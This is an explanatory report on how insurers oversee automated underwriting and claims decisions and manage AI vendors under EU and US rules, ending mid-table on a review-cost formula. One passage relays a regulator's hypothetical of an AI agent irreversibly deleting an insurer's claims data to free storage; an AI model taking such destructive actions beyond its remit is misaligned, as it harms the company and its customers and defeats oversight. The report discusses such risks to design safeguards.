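# Human oversight of automated insurance decisions and insurers' management of AI vendors

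## Automated decisions in insurance and the rules that apply to them

Insurance companies decide whom to cover, what to charge, which claims to pay and which customers to suspect of fraud. Software now makes or shapes many of those decisions. Human oversight means having arrangements that let people in the company review, change or stop what the software does. Much of the software comes from vendors, which are outside suppliers of systems, models or data. The company therefore has to check vendors before it buys, bind them by contract and monitor them afterwards.

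An insurer, or insurance undertaking, is a company licensed to take on insurance risk. Supervisors are the public authorities that license and examine insurers, such as a national authority in an EU country or the insurance department of a US state. Most of their recent guidance concerns AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. The EU AI Act defines them similarly, and supervisors elsewhere use close variants.

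### A motor claim and a life application

Suppose a driver scrapes a wall and reports the damage through the insurer's app. A chatbot takes the report, requests photographs and opens a file. An image model, which the insurer licenses from a vendor, estimates the repair cost. Another model compares the claim with past ones and produces a fraud score, perhaps using a database that several insurers share. If the estimate is below, say, €2,000 and the fraud score is low, the system pays the claim automatically. This is called straight-through processing, which means that no human is involved from intake to decision. If either number is too high, the file goes to a claims handler, who sees the estimate and the score and then pays, negotiates or refuses.

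The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets global standards for insurance supervision. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives examples of AI in claims work, including the rapid analysis of invoices and images, and chatbots that take the first notice of a loss.

The customer has more at stake in the life insurance application. A woman of 45 wants cover that would pay off her mortgage if she died. An underwriting model uses mortality tables and her age, health, family history, habits and occupation to estimate her probability of dying within the term. The insurer may add data from a vendor. IAIS observes that personal data in insurance increasingly comes from secondary sources as well as from customers, and the applicant may not know what those sources contain. Depending on the model's output, the insurer offers cover at the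 standard price, at a higher price or with an exclusion for some condition, refuses cover, or refers the application to a human underwriter. A refusal of cover, a higher premium and a denied claim are all adverse decisions, meaning decisions that harm the customer.

### Deciding and informing

A system decides when its output takes effect without anyone's agreement, as when the rule in the motor example releases a payment. It informs when a person still has to act on the output. The fraud score does both, since it helps trigger automatic payment of a small claim but is shown to a handler on a large one. Whether a model decides or informs therefore depends on how the insurer uses it.

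The line between automated and human decisions is even less clear in practice, because a person can review a decision without affecting it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example from outside insurance, a ride-hailing platform where humans oversee drivers' pay on paper, but in practice the algorithm alone sets it and appeals rarely change the outcome.

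Perhaps for that reason, the main regimes also cover systems that support decisions without making them. Under the Commission's draft, a life or health insurance system is high-risk if its purpose is to provide information for a potential decision on cover. The US approach is similar. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), one state's version of a national model text, applies to AI systems that "make or support" decisions, though the degree of human involvement is one of several criteria for grading a system's risk.

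In *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) asked for fully automated engines and decision-support tools to be treated separately. The request has some merit, because an underwriter who really does reconsider each case is a safeguard. But separate treatment would have let insurers avoid the stricter rules by adding a person to the end of the process, even if that person never disagreed with the model. Article 6(3) of the AI Act allows only narrow exemptions, for instance for tools that do preparatory work or improve work a person has already finished, and none for systems that profile individuals. The distinction between full automation and decision support matters more in data protection law, where the legal tests for human review depend on it.

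### The insurer stays responsible

An insurer is responsible for its automated decisions, even when another company built the system. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) states in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that insurers are "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, including those they develop with third parties. An insurer may hand some oversight functions to another company, but it remains responsible. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) holds that an insurer should oversee a provider's AI system as closely as one it developed itself.

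US states reach the same result through their existing statutes. Because those statutes govern the insurer's decisions, the Connecticut Insurance Department expects the insurer to investigate a vendor and its system well enough to ensure that the resulting decisions meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. The state's rating laws, which forbid excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory premiums, among other things, apply however the premium is calculated. If the image model in the motor example consistently underestimates repair costs, the insurer cannot satisfy its supervisor by blaming the vendor.

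IAIS acknowledges that third-party systems often come with limited access to the underlying code, infrastructure and sources of training data, which can weaken human oversight. Where a vendor's intellectual property rights limit this access, the insurer's duties are not reduced, and EIOPA expects it to compensate by other means, such as contract clauses, external audits, testing and monitoring.

Vendors can have legal duties too. For high-risk systems, the AI Act places obligations on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that buys a life underwriting model is a deployer, and one that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Further duties apply if the purchase amounts to outsourcing, meaning that a service provider performs a function the insurer would otherwise perform itself.

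### Which instruments bind and which guide

The texts that govern these systems include both laws and supervisory expectations, which are a supervisor's published view of how insurers should meet existing law. These expectations guide examinations, but they are not new law.

| Instrument | Date | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024, amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems in every sector | Binding and directly applicable |
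| Solvency II Directive | 2009 | Insurers and reinsurers | Binding through national law |
| Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) | 2016 | Insurers and intermediaries that distribute insurance | Binding through national law |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | 2022 | Financial entities, including insurers | Binding and directly applicable |
| EIOPA opinion | August 2025 | National supervisors in the EU | Supervisory expectations, no new requirements |
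| IAIS application paper | July 2025 | Mainly supervisors worldwide | Guidance and examples, no new requirements |
| NAIC model bulletin | December 2023 | Insurers in each state that issues it | Supervisory expectations based on state law |

Solvency II, the IDD and DORA already apply to most of what an insurer does with AI, although they are not AI laws. Article 41 of Solvency II requires an effective system of governance, proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the business, and Article 46 requires internal controls. Article 17 of the IDD requires distributors to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests, and Article 25 requires a process for approving and reviewing products. DORA requires insurers to have a framework for managing technology risks and to maintain and test business continuity plans.

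In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion interpreting these provisions for systems that barely existed, or that few insurers used, when legislators approved the provisions. The opinion does not bind insurers, but supervisors will probably consult it when deciding whether an insurer has breached Solvency II. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are applying the opinion.

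The IAIS paper takes a similar approach on a larger scale. The association has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its standards, the Insurance Core Principles, describe what a supervisor should require of insurers, and its application papers explain how to put those principles into practice. IAIS proposes no new standards for AI at this stage because it considers the existing ones still adequate.

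In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC adopted its model bulletin on 4 December 2023, but it applies to insurers only when a state issues its own version. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, most recently Hawaii in December 2025, according to the NAIC's adoption list (2026). The list shows four large exceptions, California, Colorado, New York and Texas, which have their own regulations or guidance.

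The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the bulletin as a reminder that insurers must comply with existing law, and notes that it is not a model law. Above all, the bulletin calls for a written programme for the responsible use of AI systems that covers governance, risk controls, internal audit and vendors. Insurers may show compliance in other ways, and the Connecticut Insurance Department says it does not aim to prescribe specific practices. But the department does require insurers based in the state to file an AI certification every year. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed going further, with ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims and mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

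### The split in EU law

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. The insurance entry, point 5(c), covers AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing of natural persons in life and health insurance. The Act treats these systems as high-risk because a badly designed one can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination, with serious consequences for a person's life and health.

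The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 define the terms. Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny or revoke cover, or on what conditions. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. Either use is enough to bring a system within scope. Health insurance includes accident and sickness cover and private long-term care insurance, and life insurance includes policies that repay a loan when the borrower dies. Motor insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products are out of scope.

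The woman's life insurance application falls in the high-risk category. The motor claim falls outside it because it concerns motor insurance and, separately, because it is a claim. Under the draft, even health insurance claims fall outside the category, since checking whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is neither risk assessment nor pricing. The Commission concedes that systems that make these checks might affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance. It is a little strange that the strict regime covers a model that raises a health premium slightly but not one that helps an insurer refuse to pay for an operation.

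Fraud detection is harder to classify. *Recital 58*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats systems for detecting financial fraud as outside the high-risk category, along with those that calculate insurers' capital requirements. But a life insurance pricing system is still high-risk if it also has a fraud feature. In the Commission's reading, the feature is exempt only if it is a separate system. An insurer that buys underwriting and fraud checks as one package will have to work out where one system ends and the other begins.

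Not everyone accepts these boundaries. The AAE had asked for compulsory motor liability insurance to be covered, although the wording of point 5(c) leaves little room for that. PensionsEurope (2026) wants the Commission to remove personal pension products from the draft because the Act refers only to life and health insurance. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, says the guidelines will decide whether life and health pricing models fall within the high-risk category. They cannot settle that question in law, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

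The EIOPA opinion covers insurance AI systems that are neither high-risk nor prohibited under the AI Act. For these systems, the Act adds little beyond transparency, staff AI literacy and voluntary codes of conduct. Transparency includes telling customers when a chatbot is answering them. Nearly all other requirements come from insurance law, which also applies to mathematical models that are not AI systems. Insurers use many older statistical models, so an insurer gains less than it might hope from arguing that a pricing formula is not AI.

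### When the high-risk duties start

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which gives the new date in point 40 of its first article, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the change. The postponement covers the requirements for the systems themselves, including human oversight, and the matching duties of providers and deployers.

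The AI Act's specific duties do not yet apply to life and health pricing, and the EIOPA opinion excludes it to avoid overlapping with those duties. EIOPA makes clear that Solvency II, the IDD and DORA still apply in full, but insurers have to work out how these rules apply to their pricing models without guidance from the opinion. Many will presumably follow the opinion anyway.

Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. If an insurer puts a life underwriting model into service in November 2027, the model would stay outside those rules unless its design changed significantly, for example in a redesign a year later.

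## Grading AI systems by risk and assigning responsibility

An insurer cannot have people watch every AI system equally closely, so it has to decide which systems need the most attention and who will provide it. To make both decisions, it needs an inventory of the AI systems it uses.

### What the inventory records

US state regulators are drafting a form that examiners would send to insurers, which includes a request for a model inventory. Under the draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), each entry gives the model's name, what it does, the wider process it belongs to and the business area that uses it. It also covers the model's effect on consumers, its financial effect and its inherent risk, which is the risk before the insurer's controls reduce it. For the image model in the motor example, the insurer might write that the claims department uses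 it to estimate repair costs and release small payments automatically, and that a consistent error could leave many drivers underpaid before anyone noticed.

An annex to the EIOPA opinion suggests that insurers keep fuller records for riskier systems. The annex draws on the work of an expert group and is only illustrative. Insurers would record why they chose one type of algorithm over another, how they labelled their data and what level of performance they consider satisfactory. For high-impact systems only, they would also keep the training data and every setting, including the seeds of the random number generator, so that someone could rebuild the model. If that is too burdensome, they may use other measures that keep the model auditable.

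An insurer can match oversight to risk only if it keeps an inventory of its AI systems, because it cannot compare or oversee systems it doesn't know about. Scott Kosnoff of the law firm Faegre Drinker and Anthony Habayeb of the AI governance company Monitaur made a similar point to regulators, according to NAIC's minutes for March 2026. Kosnoff's firm has helped clients write an intake form, which a department submits to the insurer's governance committee when it proposes a new use of AI. The department answers questions about possible effects on policyholders, applicants, employees and the company's finances. Habayeb added that no committee can review everything, so someone has to sort the proposals first.

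Entries also go out of date. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best described to the NAIC group how a pilot works well, more people use the tool for more purposes, and only later does the company realise that it never updated the surrounding process. A system's capabilities can also change without any change to its model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, without retraining. An entry should therefore record what a system can access and what it may do, and a change in either should prompt a new assessment.

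### Whether systems that only inform belong on the list

In December 2025 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, asked regulators to shorten the list by excluding algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. According to NAIC's minutes for that month, Amanda Theisen, an Iowa regulator, replied that such systems still influence decisions and should stay on the list. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the model bulletin already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. A property insurers' association proposed listing only high-risk uses. The regulators declined that too, because the first part of the form was meant to find out what insurers use.

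The ACLI's concern about cost is fair, since a long inventory takes staff time and may make it harder to notice the few systems that matter. But an insurer cannot know which systems are high-risk until it has looked at them, and listing a system takes much less work than fully assessing it. The exclusion would also have created the same loophole as treating decision-support tools separately, which the AAE wanted in Europe.

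The NAIC draft, written by regulators, separates systems that automate a decision, systems that augment it by suggesting an answer, and systems that support it by providing information without a suggestion. Insurers count all three types, but only models that automate or augment consumer decisions qualify as having a direct consumer impact. The motor fraud score is hard to classify because a score of 93 out of 100 is nominally only information, yet most claims handlers would read it as advice to investigate.

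In July 2026 the ACLI tried again, asking regulators to leave out generalised linear models, the transparent statistical formulas that insurers have long used for pricing. It argued that the models' risks come mainly from how companies govern and use them. The August draft kept the models in because they too can discriminate unfairly, but gave them a separate column so that a regulator could quickly see whether an insurer used nothing more complex.

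### EIOPA's two steps

Once a system is on the list, EIOPA expects the insurer to assess its impact and then to choose measures that match.

The insurer assesses the risks an AI system poses to customers and to the company. For customers, it considers how much data the system processes and how sensitive the data is, how many customers the system affects and whether some are vulnerable, how autonomously the system acts, and whether it could harm someone, for instance through discrimination. It also considers whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. For the company, it considers whether a failure would interrupt critical work, damage finances or reputation, or breach legal obligations.

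The assessment is itself proportionate, so a quick one is enough where the insurer expects minimal impact. This is slightly circular, because the insurer needs some idea of the impact before it knows how carefully to assess it. A short intake form can solve this problem, provided that a doubtful answer leads to the longer assessment.

In the second step, the insurer decides how much data governance, documentation, explanation, human oversight and testing the system needs. EIOPA expects very little for systems with low impact and much more for riskier ones. It does not prescribe how many grades to use or where to divide them. Two insurers could therefore grade the same product from a vendor differently, and both could be right if one uses it to sort post and the other to settle claims.

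### The IAIS criteria

IAIS gives a longer list of 16 criteria in its Table 3. Nine concern outcomes for policyholders and the insurer, such as unlawful discrimination or disruption of claims handling. The other seven concern the model and its use, including the quality of its data and whether it recalibrates itself after approval. Three of the 16 bear directly on human oversight and vendors.

Autonomy is the extent to which humans take part in the final decision. EIOPA uses a similar criterion. Human involvement is also a control, so an insurer can count it twice, first to lower the grade and then to meet the requirements for that grade. The NAIC draft partly avoids this by using inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. If a claims model is graded "moderate" only because a handler checks its output, the grade partly reflects the handler's work. It would be safer to grade the model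 as though the check might fail, and to record the check separately.

Reversibility covers how easily the insurer can undo an outcome, and whether customers can ask how the system reached it and obtain redress. EIOPA expects redress mechanisms generally but does not list reversibility among its impact criteria. That seems a weakness, since systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of lasting harm. For example, an insurer can top up a low repair payment a month later, but it cannot insure someone who died after it wrongly refused her life insurance.

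The IAIS criterion for third parties is how far the insurer's decisions rely on a small number of AI or data providers. Imsirovic instead judged dependence by whether the insurer can independently test, challenge or override the vendor's system. These measures can give different results. An insurer with six vendors may have little concentration but be unable to examine any of their models, while an insurer with one vendor may have full testing rights but no alternative if that vendor fails.

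Trade bodies have complained that supervisors ask for too much detail. The ACLI called the US form's table of 25 types of data overly broad, burdensome and of limited regulatory value. The IAIS states that its criteria are "not a checklist" and that their importance depends on the system and the insurer. In its draft, the NAIC similarly states that its questions about an insurer's AI programme create no new requirements. These assurances settle whether the lists are legally binding, but a cautious compliance officer who knows an examiner has a list of 16 criteria will probably address all 16. For a low-risk system, a sentence explaining why most of them do not apply should be enough.

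### The four-level scale in the United States

A common scale would make grades comparable between insurers. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reported in April 2026 that regulators were developing a taxonomy with four levels, from low to unacceptable risk. The NAIC minutes describe a more tentative proposal. Dorothy Andrews, a data scientist and actuary on the NAIC's staff, presented possible ways to put the model bulletin into practice, including a risk taxonomy to guide how much governance, testing and scrutiny each use of AI should receive. She also suggested model cards, which are short summaries of what a model does, how well it performs and its risk level.

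At the end of August 2026, the examination form did not yet include the scale. Under the NAIC draft, each insurer sets its own risk criteria and reports only the resulting classification (for example, "high, moderate, low, etc."). Regulators can request and question an insurer's method, but they cannot assume that one company's "moderate" means the same as another's. The group planned two more rounds of comment before considering the form for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

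### Three systems graded

The table applies the EIOPA and IAIS criteria to three systems at an imaginary European insurer. The grades are illustrative, and another insurer might reasonably grade the systems differently.

| System | Facts that set the grade | Grade | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Staff use it to find policy wordings and then read the original; mistakes are easy to correct | Low | It summarises medical records for decisions, answers customers directly or gains permission to change files |
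| Motor claims triage | Pays small claims with no human involved; affects many customers; uses a vendor's image model; the insurer can correct a wrong payment | Medium | It starts refusing claims automatically, or the insurer extends it to injury claims |
| Life underwriting score | Uses health data; affects access to cover; a wrong refusal may be impossible to repair | High | Very little, because in the EU the use itself makes the system high-risk |

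The document search tool is the easiest to grade, but its grade is perhaps the easiest to get wrong later. IAIS uses document retrieval as an example of lower risk. But the insurer might replace the tool with an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps towards a goal without human input at each one, and let it tidy the archive. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, gave the NAIC group the example of an agent that irreversibly deletes a company's claims data to free up storage. The agent would still make no decisions about customers, but its failure could cripple the insurer. Permission to delete files should therefore raise the risk grade, even if the underlying model is the same.

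In motor claims triage, referral rules are the written conditions for sending a case to a person, and they send only the larger or more suspicious claims to a handler. Automatic payment of the other claims can still harm customers. If the image model estimates €900 for a €1,400 repair, the driver loses €500 and no employee has seen the file. The system therefore falls between low and high risk, because it can underpay customers without review, but the sums are small and the insurer can correct them. The line of business raises the grade less than it might because cover for damage to one's own car is generally optional in the EU, while motor liability insurance is compulsory. If the insurer used the same system for injured third parties, the grade should rise.

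The life underwriting score would be high-risk under almost any method, as it already is under the AI Act. Having an underwriter approve each decision would lower the score's autonomy but not its legal class. The insurer's own assessment is still useful because it shows where the risk comes from. For example, if the score can only accept applicants at the standard price and everyone else goes to an underwriter, wrong refusals depend mostly on the underwriters, so the insurer should spend more of its effort checking how they use the score.

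### Who answers for what

Each system on the list also needs people who are accountable for it. EIOPA expects insurers to define roles and escalation procedures in policy documents, and describes the main roles as follows.

| Role | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Board | The overall use of AI in the company, including the policy on it; members need to know how the company uses AI and what could go wrong |
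| Compliance and audit functions | Verifying that the company's use of AI complies with the law |
| Actuarial function | Controls on AI systems in its own field, such as those that affect the reserves for future claims |
| Data protection officer | Verifying that AI systems process personal data lawfully |
| AI officer (optional) | Oversight and advice for all functions |

An insurer may appoint an AI officer, set up an AI or data committee, or do both. Small insurers may find either excessive. Appointing an AI officer can also create a problem if other managers start to treat AI as that person's responsibility. EIOPA gives the officer an advisory and oversight role, and the board remains responsible.

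EIOPA's list omits the department that uses the system every day. Someone in claims has to notice when the image model starts to perform poorly on a new type of headlamp, because the board and the auditors are unlikely to see it first. The responsibility matrix that IAIS suggests would fill this gap by setting out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, from design, approval and procurement through deployment and monitoring to decommissioning, with a structured handover between stages.

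IAIS is particularly concerned with responsibility after launch, which may pass from the data scientist who handled the initial deployment to the business area as the system adapts to new policyholder information. For example, a data scientist might install the life underwriting score and hand it to the head of underwriting in March, and by October the score might have recalibrated itself on new applications. The head of underwriting would then be responsible for a model that nobody has tested in its present form, and the data scientist may have moved to another project. A good handover would cover the model's known weaknesses, the changes that require a new test and who must arrange it.

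According to IAIS, the people who oversee a system should also be independent of those who developed it. This is hard for a small insurer with only one or two people who understand the model. Outsourcing some of the oversight may help, although EIOPA expects the relevant parties to stay independent of one another.

### Human oversight as a substitute for explanation

The insurer may still be unable to explain how one of its systems reaches its results. EIOPA accepts this for some systems, such as those that process images, video or text, if no suitable alternative exists. It says other measures, including data governance and human oversight, may then compensate. IAIS takes the same position. EIOPA cites no study to support the claim, and whether it holds depends on what the human can see.

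It holds fairly well for the image model. A claims handler cannot tell why the model estimated €900, but she does not need to, because she has the same photographs and the skill to judge them. She can see that the wing needs replacing as well as the bumper, and correct the figure.

The fraud score is different. If it draws on a database shared by several insurers, the handler may see a high score without the records behind it. She can investigate the claim, but finding nothing would not show that the score was wrong, and the customer has to wait while she does. A second handler would not help much, since neither could see the records the model used.

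Bias is even harder to catch by reviewing individual decisions. IAIS warns that a complex model can combine details such as address, job and shopping habits into a close substitute for ethnicity without its programmers noticing. A reviewer is even less likely to notice, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. The insurer can see the pattern only by comparing results across many customers, which requires statistical testing.

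Insurers' limited access to vendor systems weakens human oversight and often makes the systems hard to explain too, so insurers may be unable to rely on one to make up for the other. In such cases, IAIS suggests adding other safeguards, including backup systems, mechanical controls on inputs and outputs, and switches that stop the system under conditions set in advance.

Even where human review can compensate, it takes time. To check a summary of a 60-page medical file, a handler has to read much of the file, which takes up most of the time the summary was meant to save. People under pressure are likely to skip that work. Kosnoff warned the NAIC group about "human drift", in which staff short of time cut corners and come to rely too heavily on the machine.

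EIOPA's condition that no suitable alternative exists is therefore important. An insurer can probably meet it when analysing photographs, because simple formulas do poorly there. Meeting it will be harder for a fraud score or a household insurance price, because EIOPA lists alternatives, such as using a more explainable algorithm or using the complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one.

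## Sending cases from the machine to a human

After grading an AI system, an insurer has to decide when people see its work. Reviewers can approve every decision before it takes effect, step in only on exceptions, or review finished decisions in batches.

### Three positions for people

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tests a system in which a person reviews every recommendation. One AI agent reads a business's application and drafts a recommendation. A second agent, the critic, looks for mistakes, and the first agent revises its draft once. An underwriter then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Underwriters took about two hours per case by hand, but five to ten minutes to review the agents' work. At the $50 to $60 an hour that Roy and Singh assume for an underwriter, a review costs roughly $4 to $10. That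 is cheap for a commercial policy but expensive for a small claim such as a broken wing mirror, and the customer has to wait until someone is free.

Having a person approve each decision also misses biases that show only across many files. After reading a competent draft, the reviewer may not look hard for faults. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Roy and Singh suggest regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

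When people handle only exceptions, straight-through processing handles the rest. The US insurer Lemonade is a well-documented example. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017), the company reported that its claims bot ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms on a claim for a stolen $979 coat and approved payment within three seconds. In Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025), a Lemonade executive said the company handled well over half of its pet claims instantly. According to Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, a software vendor's page that cites the company's annual report for 2025, about 55% of all claims involved no human.

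Routine cases then cost almost nothing to decide, but people see only the cases that are referred to them under the rules. The underpaid driver's claim in the motor example never reached a handler because the model's mistake kept the estimate below the referral limit.

In aggregate review, people study finished decisions through statistics or by opening a sample of files. This costs little per decision and can reveal patterns, but it comes too late for the customers in the sample unless the insurer corrects their cases. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) on Lemonade covers January 2021 to September 2022. In one sample of 109 claims, examiners found 35 that the company had not investigated thoroughly, with consequences such as overpayment or underpayment. The department closed its file in July 2025, almost three years after the period ended. The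 report shows how common a fault can become before an outside examiner counts it, but it is weak evidence about Lemonade's AI because its list of violations does not separate claims settled by software from claims handled by staff.

An insurer can combine these positions. For example, an underwriter might approve every refusal of life cover, handlers might see only unusual motor claims, and an analyst might compare the results of both systems every quarter.

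### Eight kinds of referral rule

Referral rules determine which cases count as exceptions. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) recommend that insurers specify which outputs need manual approval.

| Reason for referral | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | The image model's confidence in its repair estimate is 62%, and the rule requires 80% | Models can be confident and wrong |
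| Amount at stake | A repair estimate exceeds €2,000 | Small errors can affect many customers, and an estimate that is too low escapes the rule |
| Adverse decision | The underwriting model would refuse a life insurance applicant | The reviewer may simply confirm the refusal |
| Vulnerable customer | A recently widowed claimant tells the chatbot he cannot cope with the forms | The insurer often does not know |
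| Missing or conflicting data | An applicant says she has never smoked, but a medical report mentions cigarettes | The system has to detect the gap or conflict |
| Unfamiliar case | A claim concerns a new type of vehicle that was not in the training data | Unfamiliar cases can look ordinary to a model |
| Random sample | A handler checks 2% of automatically paid claims | Rare errors take a long time to appear |
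| Customer request | A driver disputes the estimate and asks for a person | Customers may not know that they can ask, or that the figure is wrong |

Random sampling is more important than its place in the table suggests, because it lets the insurer estimate how many errors occur in cases that show no signs of trouble. The other rules select cases that do show such signs. Customer requests reveal a few of the remaining errors, but mostly those that customers can notice. A driver might challenge a low repair estimate after getting a quote from a garage, but few people could tell that a health premium was 6% too high.

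Some rules for sending cases to a human depend on facts that ordinary code can check, and others on a model's judgement. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a system for commercial property and motor insurance that uses both. Six "hard stops" always send an application to an underwriter, for instance if the insured value exceeds $10 million, the fleet has more than 20 vehicles, or a driver has had two or more major violations in three years. Four milder warnings, including one for unrenovated buildings more than 40 years old, only lower a confidence score. If that score falls below 0.80, the application also goes to an underwriter.

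Singh and Bhowmick tested the system on 20 synthetic applications. It handled all six hard-stop cases correctly, but only two of the six warning cases and two of the four cases it should have referred for low confidence. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 75% for a single AI model that received the whole application in one prompt. However, the single model missed one hard stop, quoting a premium of $5,200 for a courier firm whose main driver had three serious violations, including drink-driving.

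Twenty cases are too few to rank the two systems, and a single expert set the correct answers. Still, it is unsurprising that the hard stops worked best, since code will always correctly compare a driver's three violations with a limit of two. The remaining risk is that the language model extracts the wrong number of violations from the application. If it finds only one of the three, the hard stop doesn't trigger.

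A confidence-score threshold of 0.80 means little until the insurer has compared scores with results and found, for example, that decisions scored at 0.80 are correct about 80% of the time.

### Tests of AI agents that refer cases

An agent that reads applications also has to detect when it lacks the information to decide. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, using 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance. They wrote a 143-page underwriting guide with the help of a language model and created five applications for each of 127 types of business. Some applications met every condition, some openly broke a rule, and some required a calculation, such as working out a shop's grocery area from its total floor space. Others left out a decisive fact, which the system could find in outside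 data in some cases but not in others.

Each system had to accept, reject or refer the application. The researchers compared three designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Design | All 635 applications correct | Correct when the decisive fact was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 77.6% | 56.7% |
| One prompt with passages retrieved from the guide | 76.9% | 53.5% |
| Several agents that check for missing facts, search outside data and review the reasoning | 86.5% | 84.3% |

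Retrieving the rules did not help by itself. The improvement came from separate steps for finding gaps and filling them. The best design still wrongly decided roughly 20 of the 127 applications in which the decisive fact was unavailable. The researchers also defaulted to human review whenever the software could not read the model's answer, which seems sensible for any insurer.

Roy and Singh found a similar benefit from adding the critic. On 500 commercial cases with expert answers, it raised recommendation accuracy from 92% to 96% and reduced the number of risky applications that the system wrongly recommended accepting from 18 to 5. In a separate test of 30 cases with contradictory data, the critic raised the number detected from 13 to 27. One restaurant, for example, said it served no alcohol but attached a menu with a full bar. In 20 cases from unfamiliar lines of business, the system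 with the critic deferred to a human every time, while the agent alone did so in four.

These figures measure the accuracy of the system's recommendations, not of the underwriters' final decisions. Roy and Singh used curated cases and regard their results as an upper bound on performance in real use. Newer models would probably score higher on all three tests, but an insurer would still need to test referral on its own files, which include blurry scans and forms that brokers left incomplete.

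### Machines that approve and people who refuse

Under the adverse-decision rule, the machine may approve a case but only a person may refuse it. Lemonade (2021) publicly adopted this position after criticism of a tweet about "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos. The company said it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. It said it used facial recognition to flag claims that one person had submitted under different identities, and that human investigators reviewed those claims.

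A good argument for this design is that it puts human reviewers where customers have the most to lose. A wrong refusal harms a customer, who may give up without complaining, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money, and it can budget for some of these losses. Some US laws go further and allow only clinicians to make certain health insurance denials.

If a system can accept applications by itself but a person must review every refusal, the amount of human review depends on how many applications end in refusal. Richardson and colleagues let their system reject applications by itself. In their data, the correct answer was rejection for 345 of the 635 applications and referral for another 163, so under the asymmetric rule a person would have had to see at least 508, or 80%. They deliberately included many difficult applications, and most insurers would refuse a smaller share. But an insurer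 with strict acceptance rules might find that the asymmetric rule saves it little work.

A more serious weakness appears when the machine prepares the refusal. In Singh and Bhowmick's system, the courier firm's file reaches the underwriter with the broken rule, the agents' explanations and a recommended action of "DECLINE". Disagreeing takes the underwriter much longer than agreeing, because it means building a case against a file that already looks complete. The refusal will be recorded as a person's decision even if that person added nothing to the machine's assessment.

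The referral itself may influence the reviewer too. In *When life hands you lemons, a computer judges you*, a commentary on Lemonade, the law firm Bricker Graydon asks whether algorithms might send people who speak English as a second language to human review more often, delaying their payments and predisposing the reviewers. The firm presents these as questions, not findings. An insurer could investigate by comparing referral rates and waiting times across customer groups. It could also add some files that the system would have approved to the reviewers' queue, so that reviewers do not assume something is wrong with every file they receive.

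The insurer also has to define what counts as a refusal. The Illinois examiners criticised Lemonade's handling of 23 of the 109 claims because it had misinformed claimants, for instance about why it had denied part of a claim or about the amounts in its approval email. An approval can therefore include a partial refusal. If the machine may "approve" €900 for a €1,400 repair, the asymmetric design does not protect the driver. A safer rule would treat any payment below the amount claimed as an adverse decision, but it would send many more cases to people.

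### When a review is worth its cost

Richardson and colleagues say that where to set the boundary between accepting, rejecting and referring a case is a policy choice that depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, of review and of delay. A simple formula makes most of these costs explicit. The values below are illustrative, but the 4% error rate matches that of Roy and Singh's system with the critic.

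| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the machine is wrong | 4% |
| L | Loss from that error | €5,000 |
| d | Share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches | 60% or 15% |
| c | Cost of one review | €40 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer spoils a correct decision | 1% |
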